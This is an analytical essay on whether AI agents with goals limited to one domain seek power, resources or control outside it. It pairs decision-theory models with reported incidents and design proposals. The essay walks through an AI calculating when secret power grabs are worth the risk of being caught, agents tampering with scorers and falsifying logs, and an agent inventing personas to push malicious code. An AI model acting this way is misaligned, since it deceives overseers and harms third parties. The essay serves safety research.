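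If any standing bridge will do, the bridge builder mainly wants protection from disasters such as a power cut. It has more use for extra computers if only the best possible design will do.

### Why Gallow finds only weak biases

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he describes the possible outcomes in more detail, treating each as a complete way for the world to be, including what the agent did to bring it about. He assumes that every world has the same expected desirability to the agent, that deviations above and below that level are equally likely, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

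For any two acts in a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, if its desires follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an uncertain act averages over many worlds, so it tends to be middling, while a certain act is more often the best or the worst. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 percent.
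- It leans towards keeping its present desires, at least in many simple decisions. An agent that keeps them can pick whichever prize it now prefers, while an agent that changes them may pick the other.
- It leans towards acts that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, it will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite.

None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but gives it the same choice again if it survives. Under Gallow's assumptions, the agent will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. He adds that an option that is more likely than another may still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely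 to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### Drawing goals about one domain

Neither method of drawing goals is designed to produce restricted ones. If the outcomes describe both the valley and the server room, a restricted goal must give equal utility to any two outcomes that differ only in the server room. Such goals take up no volume in the space of all utility functions, just as a line takes up no area on a page. A result about most goals could therefore be false of every restricted goal.

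We can instead draw goals about the valley alone. Suppose the valley can end up with a stone bridge, a timber bridge or no bridge. There is a 10 percent chance of a power cut, which would leave it with no bridge, and a free generator would remove that risk. Leaving ties aside, a third of randomly drawn agents like "no bridge" best. They can guarantee it either way, so we can suppose they toss a coin over the generator. The other two thirds take it. The chance that a random agent takes the generator is therefore

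2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6,

or about 83 percent.

On Gallow's approach, the agent might also like or dislike generators for their own sake. Each of the three endings can then come with or without a generator, which makes six outcomes. If we draw their values independently from the same bell curve, the agent takes the generator only about 53 percent of the time, because its random liking or dislike of generators mostly outweighs the benefit of reliable power.

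Gallow defends his approach with an agent that calculates digits of pi and might prefer not to take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms. An agent with a restricted goal would object to taking that time only if the delay left its domain worse off. Restricting the goal can therefore make an interest in useful parts of the outside more predictable, while removing any interest in the rest. For example, being able to repaint the server room would widen the range of lotteries over the whole world available to the agent, but it would add nothing to what the agent can do for the valley.

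### Counting goals doesn't settle what one agent will do

The theorem by Turner and colleagues that Thorstad criticizes compares goals by swapping rewards between states. In its main example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state. At least as many of the possible swaps favour the room with more options as favour the other room, and at least as many favour either room as favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to many agents that don't choose optimally.

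Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. A large simulated valley with no way out would be a kind of Dreamland. By the same count of states, most goals would now favour going there. If agents would do so, designers could easily keep them out of trouble. If sensible agents would instead see that these states are much alike, the number of states is also little evidence of whether they would avoid shutdown.

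He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has. A decent person doesn't become more likely to harm an old lady crossing the street because there are more crimes one could commit against her. We know what the bridge builder wants, so we can work out what it would do in its situation.

### A closed task

Suppose a finished bridge is worth 1 to the AI and an unfinished one is worth 0. The AI already has a 99 percent chance of success. Secretly arranging backup power would raise this to 99.5 percent, but if the staff catch the AI, they will end the run and the bridge will never stand. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the AI should arrange the backup only if

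(1 − *q*) × 0.995 > 0.99,

which means that *q* must be below about 0.5 percent. Even a backup that guaranteed success would justify a risk of only 1 percent, because nothing is worth more to the AI than a finished bridge.

If the AI had the same goal in the same valley but started with only a 50 percent chance of success, and the backup raised that to 99.5 percent, it should accept almost a 50 percent chance of being caught.

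The AI's other options matter too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the instrumental value of an action depends on "costs, constraints, and available alternatives". Suppose the AI could ask the staff for a generator, which would raise its chance of success to 99.4 percent with no risk of punishment. The secret backup would then be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were below about 0.1 percent.

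In some closed tasks, the agent has no use for more resources. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or developing new technology first would delay the delivery.

### An open-ended task

Now suppose the AI's utility is the number of years the simulation runs. If it leaves the outside alone, the simulation will certainly run for ten years. It could instead try to take over enough power plants and computers to keep the valley going for a million years. This has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and if it fails, the staff shut the simulation down at once. The attempt has an expected utility of

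0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,

which is a hundred times the value of the ten sure years. The AI should make the attempt even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in 100,000.

The result changes completely if later years count for less:

| How the AI values the years | Ten sure years | One-in-a-thousand chance of a million years | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 10 | 1,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |
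| Only the first ten years count | 10 | 0.01 | None is high enough |
| Each year counts 10 percent less than the one before | About 6.5 | 0.01 | More than about 65 percent |

All three AIs care only about the valley, so a small domain does not by itself limit an agent's interest in the outside. How strong that interest is depends on whether the agent's utility has a maximum it can reach, how likely it already is to reach and keep that maximum, and what it would have to give up to act on the outside.

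An upper limit on utility won't stop an agent from gambling if the agent is far below that limit. In Tarsney's model, every utility function fits on a scale from 0 to 1. If the simulation could run for at most a million years, we can assign that a value of 1. Ten years is then worth 0.00001, so the AI should still gamble.

A similar question comes up in debates about AI takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* separates an AI's ability to plan and the kind of goals it has from its overall incentives, and assumes that a rational takeover attempt needs a realistic chance of success. One commenter on it guesses that such AIs would put almost no value on the best outcome available without a takeover, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. But when goals are restricted, a lack of shared values doesn't imply this. The AI with the closed task shares none of our values,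 yet it expects to get 99 percent of what it wants without interfering with anyone, since people have little other use for the valley. The commenter's guess fits the AI that wants a million years much better.

### Does a maximizer keep buying certainty?

One reply is that the closed task is still unsafe because success is never quite certain, so a maximizer can always gain something by making it more certain. Bostrom's agent, for example, keeps counting its 32 paperclips. Tarsney's results support part of this reply. They show that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that widens its range of lotteries in every direction.

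But the AI will keep adding precautions only if the risk of each one shrinks along with the gain. Suppose each precaution halves the AI's remaining chance of failure and carries a 0.1 percent chance that the staff will catch it and end the run. The first precaution reduces the chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the second to 0.25 percent and the third to 0.125 percent. A fourth would reduce it by only about 0.06 percentage points, which is less than the risk of being caught, so the AI stops after three.

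If precautions had no drawbacks, the AI would never have a reason to stop taking them. A much more capable AI could therefore be dangerous even with a closed task, because it might be able to take over a power station with almost no chance of being caught. Some people told Gallow that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be small for a superintelligence. He answered that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires. His answer is weaker here, because we have already stipulated what the bridge builder wants. Its drawbacks are whatever makes the bridge less likely to stand, and greater ability could well reduce them.

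### From acting on the outside to harming people

Tarsney expects near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, to tempt most agents that maximize expected utility. The exceptions are agents that would do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power and trying to is usually risky, he thinks we can predict much less.

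For an agent with a restricted goal, near-absolute power would only have to cover its domain. The bridge builder might already have that power if the server is reliable and the valley contains enough stone. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, a firm that doesn't care which bridge the AI builds could leave the valley to the AI. The two conflict when the firm wants to flood the valley or use the server for something else.

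Several writers expect AIs to hold back for a different reason. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Philosophy of AI*, note that AIs may want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, partly because it may care at least modestly about their people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to assume one overriding goal, whereas people trade their goals off against one another. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry.

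An AI that cares only about the valley has no such concern for people. It might trade bridges off against forests, but only within the valley. Thorstad argues that misaligned AIs would disempower humanity only if their values were badly wrong, for instance if they gave far too little weight to the harm of doing so. A small error, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, would not be enough. An agent with a purely restricted goal would give that harm no weight, so his doubts apply mainly to whether anyone will build one.

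He thinks language models are unlikely to turn out this way because they understand human values well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize competing aims when asked about them. But an AI that cared only about its bridge might give the same answer, since the staff could end the run if it said anything else.

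## What AI systems that acted outside their test environments show

An AI can give a reassuring answer about its aims whatever they are. Better evidence comes from how systems have acted when something outside their task was useful, though this also needs careful interpretation. The oldest of these cases involves a simple system of ten transistors.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. A computer proposed ways of wiring transistors, tested each on a real circuit board, and bred new candidates from those that scored best. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell provided none.

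Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell gave credit for a strong output signal even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of measurement.

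Other circuits relied on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected to them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The circuits had no model of the laboratory, so they did not plan these effects. They were scored on the voltage at their output, and a signal from across the room counted as much as one the circuit had generated. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmers put into it. A simulated version of one of the real oscillators failed to oscillate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaks can shape a system that learns on real hardware, but it is not evidence about what an agent with a goal would do.

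### Chess players that edited the board

Language models, unlike the circuits, have learned about computers and can make plans that involve them. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told several models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The models could also run commands on the computer that hosted the game, where a text file recorded the position.

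Two models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, sometimes interfered with the game's files without encouragement. In the first version of the study, o1-preview tried this in over a third of its games and succeeded in about 6 percent of all its games. R1 tried in about a tenth and never succeeded. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work. In a later version, OpenAI's newer o3 also often did it without encouragement.

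There are three ways to explain what these models did:

- The task explanation is that the model wanted to win the game and used the file as a means.
- The score explanation is that the model wanted whatever check decided its result to come out in its favour. Its goal was then never restricted to chess, because the thing it valued was a record outside the game.
- The habit explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finding shortcuts on computers, and it did what had worked before, without any stable goal.

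The task explanation works only if editing the file counts as a way of winning. Editing would not help a model whose goal was to win an abstract game of chess, since the edited position doesn't follow from the moves. But the instruction was only to win, and o1-preview reasoned in one game that this didn't necessarily mean winning fairly. The opponent was also so strong that the models had almost no chance with legal moves. If a model still edited the file against an opponent it could easily beat, the habit explanation would be more plausible, because the edit would barely improve its chance of winning.

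### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, the agent must use a known weakness in some software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The instructions said that agents would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

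Two METR staff members and a contractor from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards off.

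Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. We would expect this if the agents were weighing their chances, because an agent with almost no chance of success by the permitted method has little to lose by trying another. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board.

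### What the agents were looking for

In one of the first accounts, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, concluded that most of the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

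Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. So they set out to make it look as if they had solved their tasks properly. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions or tamper with the scoring. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain details of how the scorer worked.

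They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking the records, so any of these agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

METR used AI agents to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
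| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, produced these classifications. METR often found its analysis unreliable and didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to support much on its own. The agents' efforts to disguise how they had obtained the flag are stronger evidence of an interest in the scorer.

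It is also evidence against the task explanation, at least if the task is the one ExploitGym's designers intended. An agent whose goal was to break into a particular program would have no reason to replace it with an easier one. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while its technical report calls them a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Both descriptions fit an agent that aims to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure.

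One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost suggested a simpler explanation. The system may have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is hard to distinguish from the score explanation, because if an agent can complete its task by deceiving the evaluator, its goal is about the evaluator's verdict.

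### Agents that gave up their own chances

Another of METR's findings is hard to explain if the agents cared only about their own scores. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own results so that others could learn from them. One agent agreed to do this although it still had a very large budget for its own task. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It expected to lose little because it believed it had already seen its flag in a way that would disqualify it. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had nothing to gain from running the experiment.

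Other agents were more careful with their own results. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might have a more than 20 percent chance of spoiling its result. We would expect an agent that wanted a good score for itself to reason this way.

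The agents might have been pursuing good scores for the whole group. They might also have learned to cooperate during training and kept doing so here. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and METR mentions a researcher's suggestion that this training could explain why agents accepted assignments from one another.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human. An agent with a purely restricted goal would have no ethical concerns of its own, though it might avoid an email that could get it caught. The few refusals therefore suggest that at least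 some of these agents had values or habits besides an interest in the task or the score.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's investigation covered how the behaviour had developed in training, which METR's did not. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, which the website gave it no way to set. It took control of the computer to change the time, and also received a reward.

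OpenAI found that such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May.

This is direct evidence for one part of the habit explanation, since training had rewarded the kinds of things the agents later did. But the same rewards could have produced a goal. An agent that copies a hidden answer gets the same reward whether it wants a high score or has merely learned to look for hidden answers, and training strengthens whichever of the two led to the copying.

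After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its public products. Such a large change suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, as it might if it were a habit. An agent that wanted a high score might also hold back if the new instructions made it expect a penalty. However, the original instructions had already warned agents that they would fail if they used other methods, and many responded by trying to hide what they did.

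### The AI Security Institute's simulated network

The case most like the bridge builder's comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests from July 2026 in which agents had to solve security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated computer network called a cyber range. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse of the models.

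AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

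Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so we can't infer from these figures that a new Mythos 5 agent would do something similar about one time in five.

AISI favours the explanation that the agent did these things to solve the challenge it had been given. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs the agent went beyond that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. An agent that cared about the task might do this if it looked faster or more reliable. If it offered no advantage, habit would be the better explanation.

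Nobody had told the agents to leave people on the internet alone, so going online didn't break an explicit rule. AISI can't say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, then as far as it knew, it never left the simulated network. Its error would be in its world model, and the incident would be weak evidence about whether it was willing to involve real people. If it knew the maintainer was real, the case looks much more like a bridge builder that deceives the staff to get a better bridge.

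### Telling the explanations apart

Testers could learn more by changing one feature of a test at a time. The explanations predict different results:

| Change to the test | The agent wants to do the task | The agent wants the score | The agent is following a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can get a passing score without doing the task | It keeps working on the task | It takes the score and stops | It does whatever training rewarded in similar settings |
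| It can do the task, but believes nobody will score it | It does the task, using outside means if they help | It loses interest | It behaves much as before |
| Outside means are available, but help with neither the task nor the score | It leaves them alone | It leaves them alone | It may use them anyway |

The Hugging Face incident was nearly the first of these tests. The agents could produce the correct flag and would have passed if they had submitted it. Because they thought the scorer would reject it, we can't tell whether they would have stopped once they had a score they trusted. Repeating the test with the same research model would be difficult because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and METR could not query it.

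All of these tests depend on what the agent believes. An agent told that nobody will score its work may suspect that somebody will. Habits and goals can also be hard to tell apart in a system that has learned to reason about scores, because the reasoning may be part of the habit. Results from many unfamiliar settings would help distinguish them, since an agent with a stable goal should find new means where its old ones don't work.

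According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to investigate whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances. An agent with a strong goal should turn to more drastic means when milder ones fail and the likely gain is worth the risk, whereas a habit is more likely to break down in situations unlike any in training.

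Nobody has yet verified the final goals of any of these systems. Their written reasoning gives some idea of what they took into account, but an agent can mention a score because it values the score or because it regards the score as a means to something else. The cases show that giving a system a bounded task isn't enough to limit its behaviour, but we don't know that any of these systems had a restricted goal, so we can't conclude that such a goal would also fail to limit it.

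The Hugging Face incident bears on the first view in one respect, because the company's servers were not the software the agents had to attack and did not keep the agents' scores. If the agents were pursuing the task or the score, they broke into those servers only as a means, hoping to find something useful there. If they were following a habit, the attack is evidence about what their training rewarded and very weak evidence about instrumental convergence.

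## Designs that leave the outside out of the agent's objective or planning

Nobody can yet verify a trained system's final goals, but developers do choose how it scores its decisions and, in some systems, what model it plans with. To keep the bridge-building AI out of the server room, they could make the score ignore whatever the AI achieves through the server room, or make the model treat the server room as unchanging. They could also have the AI work entirely in a simulated world and let people implement its designs in the real one.

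### Scoring a decision without its effects through the outside

The bridge builder has an incentive to order a backup generator because its decision affects the power supply, which affects the bridge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave that route in the world but omit it from the agent's score. The designers take four steps:

1. They draw a causal graph of the agent's decision, its utility and the variables that connect them.
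2. They mark the variables that the agent should not use as means to its goal.
3. They choose a default action and estimate how the marked variables would behave if the agent took it.
4. They score every action as if the marked variables behaved that way.

Let *a* be an action, *ā* the default action, and *Z*(*a*) the values the marked variables would take after *a*. Let *U*(*a*, *z*) be the utility that results if the agent does *a* and the marked variables have the values *z*. An ordinary agent maximizes

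E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))],

while an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

The action keeps all its other effects. The graph used to compute this score has no path from the decision to the marked variables, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push this person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stayed put, so pushing doesn't clear the short way in its calculations, and it takes the long way.

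If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to the person's position, but it gets no credit for changing that position. In one version, the agent had a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. A penalty for pushing people into rivers would have worked in this simple case, but Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for variables that are hard to write a penalty for, such as people's political beliefs.

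For the valley, the firm could mark the power supply, the staff and all other computers. In the earlier example of the backup generator, an ordinary AI expects a score of 9 if it orders the generator and 5 if it doesn't. If the default is to order nothing, ordering gets no credit for the more reliable power and scores only 4, so the AI doesn't order it. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the same figure, but here the agent uses it to choose its action.

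The AI can still take the power supply into account. Suppose a timber bridge takes one day and is worth 6, while a stone bridge takes three days and is worth 10. Whatever the AI does, there is a 50 percent chance that the staff will end the run after two days, and an unfinished bridge is worth nothing. If the designers simulate what the staff would do under a default policy, the stone bridge scores 5 and the timber bridge scores 6, so the AI builds in timber. If they use the simpler method of freezing the marked variables in their present state, the stone bridge scores 10, so the AI starts building in stone despite the 50 percent chance that the run will end before it finishes.

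The simulation leads to a better decision, but the designers need a good model of the staff. Experiments alone can't supply the estimates once the effects extend over several steps, because nobody observes a world in which the AI orders a generator and the power supply behaves as if it hadn't.

The AI may also affect the marked variables by accident, and it can be more careless with them than an ordinary AI. Suppose that detailed calculations about the river would raise the bridge's value from 8 to 10 but have a 50 percent chance of blowing a fuse and ending the run. An ordinary AI skips the calculations because their expected value is only 5. The path-specific score leaves out the AI's effects on its own power supply, whether harmful or beneficial. If the fuse would hold under the default action, the calculations therefore score 10, and the AI goes ahead with them.

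The method is therefore safe only if the marked variables are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to do harm if it influences them without an incentive to do so. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Even random recommendations caused some drift in users' preferences. The path-specific objective slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it.

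The designers also have to decide where the outside begins. On the physical reading, the valley is in the server's memory. If they marked the whole memory as outside, quarrying and building would no longer affect the score, so the AI would have no reason to do either. They would have to tell changes caused by simulated building apart from all other changes to the same chips. If they forget to mark one computer, the AI has as much reason to use it as before.

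### Planning in a model that is false on purpose

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) changes the agent's model instead. The agent records how the world responds to its actions and learns a model from the record. Its program then alters this model in a way the designers chose. The agent works out the best plan in the altered model, which Holtman calls the planning world, and takes the first action of that plan in the real world. It then observes what happened, builds a new planning world that starts from there, and plans again.

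If the valley really changes according to *d*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*d*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the bridge builder's planning world could use

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*d*ₜ, *ō*, *a*ₜ),

where *ō* is a fixed state of the outside in which the power is on and the staff do nothing. Since no action changes *ō*, no plan can gain anything by trying. This resembles the AI that knows only about the valley, but here the AI may know a great deal about the server. A leak that taught it more wouldn't matter as long as its program kept substituting *ō* for what it had learned.

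One of Holtman's examples is an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal where people can enter an improved reward function. If this agent planned with an accurate model, it would see that it could use the terminal itself to enter a function worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a 1 percent chance of winning a fight for the terminal would be enough reason to start one. Holtman's agent instead plans in a planning world where the present reward function applies forever, whatever anyone types. It therefore gains nothing from entering a new function, and makes paperclips. When people enter a new function, the next planning world uses it.

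The general method is to find every path in the planning world that runs from the agent's decision through the unwanted variable to its reward, and then delete or reroute arrows on it. Deleting the reward altogether always works, but it leaves the agent no reason to do anything useful, so the difficulty is in removing only the unwanted incentive.

The model differs from the world whenever something changes that the model holds fixed. Suppose the staff flood the valley every Monday. On Tuesday, the AI sees that its piers are gone and plans from a valley without piers. But in its planning world the staff still do nothing, so it rebuilds the piers in the same place every week. It would also start a bridge that takes three days to build two days before the end of the run.

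The parts of the model that are supposed to be accurate may also be wrong, so an action that works in the model may do damage in the real world. Altering the model can make such errors more likely by requiring the agent to predict situations it has never seen. For instance, Holtman describes a question-answering system that plans as if its users always saw a blank screen, so that it has no incentive to manipulate them. The system's records may contain no case of users seeing a blank screen.

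A false model can also leave an incentive in place indirectly. Suppose the paperclip agent has a stop button that does nothing in its planning world. It has no direct reason to guard the button, but it might consider threatening people into helping it make paperclips, and its model may predict that threats work better once it has blocked their access to the button. The bridge builder could have a similar incentive if the staff in its planning world couldn't touch the server but could still give engineering advice. Removing the staff from the planning world would prevent this, but the AI could then never plan to ask them anything.

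Even if the terminal's signal is worthless to the agent, the agent could still have a reason to turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal nearby. Such cases help explain why *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) claims only that an earlier version of the terminal design suppresses the incentive to manipulate people "partially, and sometimes fully".

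Designers can also use the false model to set a trap. Holtman proposes surrounding the agent's hardware with burglar alarms and placing a button nearby that gives more reward than the agent could gain by tampering. An agent that discovers how to fool the alarms will try to press the button first. Pressing it shuts the agent down in the real world, but the planning world omits the shutdown, so the agent has no reason to avoid the button.

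All this requires a model that designers can alter. Holtman warns that a learned model may be almost a black box, with nothing in it that people can recognize as a server or a member of staff. The method suits systems that keep their model separate from their planning. Holtman expects that training a system without this separation to imitate a counterfactual planner could take impractically long, although simple additions such as a stop button would be easy. Language-model agents usually have no separate model for designers to edit.

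### Copying designs from a toy world

The proposal to use AIs as engineers in a toy world would avoid editing a model of our world, because the AI's calculations would not include our world. If engineers built a copy of the AI's bridge across a real river and it cracked in winter, they might find that water in the toy world never freezes. They would then add ice to the toy world and have the AI design another bridge.

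The radio circuits from Layzell's experiment partly inspired the proposal. But the experiment also shows why designs may transfer poorly, because one of the working oscillators relied on something that a simulation of it left out.

The critic who doubted that the designs would work in our world noted that unstated constraints usually help human engineers by narrowing their search. An agent couldn't infer from the valley that people must be able to walk across the bridge, that boats must pass under it, or that a crew can't lay ten thousand stones in one minute. The proposer's reply that known physics is often enough doesn't address such requirements, and the firm would have to discover them one failed design at a time.

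The corrections also bring information about our world into the valley. An AI that remembered last week's valley might try to work out why water had started to freeze. The firm could avoid this by starting a fresh copy after each correction. The firm should also avoid training the AI on whether the real bridges stand, because that would reward the AI for effects in our world and might give it a goal about real bridges.

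### Designs that contain agents

The proposal's main hazard can arise even if the AI has no interest in us. Suppose the sturdiest bridge in the valley has a controller that adjusts the cables to the wind. The AI could program the controller with the valley's physics, or it could build one that works out what kind of world it is in and then does whatever keeps the bridge up. Both controllers pass every test in the valley, where adjusting the cables is the only thing they can do.

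If engineers copy the second controller into a real bridge, it may work out that it is in a much larger world, with people it can manipulate and computers it can break into. If it wants the bridge to stand, it has the usual reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. The AI in the valley didn't plan this and gains nothing from it, but its indifference to our world also gives it no reason to prefer the safer controller.

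One of the proposal's three remedies is to design the AI so that it never proposes a solution containing an agent. This rules out many useful machines, and someone has to decide what counts as an agent, separating a harmless thermostat from a controller that learns.

Another remedy is to have inspectors check finished designs for agents and reject any design that contains one. An AI that cares only about the valley has no reason to hide an agent from the inspectors, which makes agents easier to detect. But if developers trained the AI to avoid rejection, they would also reward it for designs containing agents that the inspectors missed.

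The remaining remedy allows the AI's designs to include agents if they share its restriction, which means they try to affect only the toy world and build only agents that do the same. Such a cable controller would treat readings from a real wind gauge as information about the toy valley. Its adjustments would suit the real bridge to the extent that the two worlds matched, and it would have no reason to use the people crossing the bridge.

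### Successors under the same restriction

The first two remedies are useless when the AI's task is to design a better AI, since the result has to be an agent. The proposer would instead turn the restriction into a formal requirement. The AI would design a more capable successor that optimizes only over toy worlds and passes the requirement on to any agents it builds. The original AI would do this because people had assigned it the task, not because a successor would help it with some other goal. People would then inspect the successor and decide whether to run it. The proposer hoped this could lead to a controlled intelligence explosion, in which each AI helps design a more capable one.

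Nobody has written the formal requirement. A commenter objected that "design it in such a way" is of little use without a recipe or a proof that one exists, since one could just as well propose designing an AI to be friendly. The proposer agreed that a recipe was needed and hadn't meant to suggest that the step was easy. It might be about as hard as building a general-purpose AI with the right goals, though the proposer didn't expect so.

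Holtman finds the same difficulty with counterfactual planners. An agent that builds a helper does so to earn more reward in its planning world, where the stop button does nothing, so it has no reason to give the helper a stop button. One of Holtman's safeguards stops the agent when it expects to earn more than a preset limit, which may happen before the helper is finished. If it happens after the helper is finished, the safeguard does not stop the helper. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

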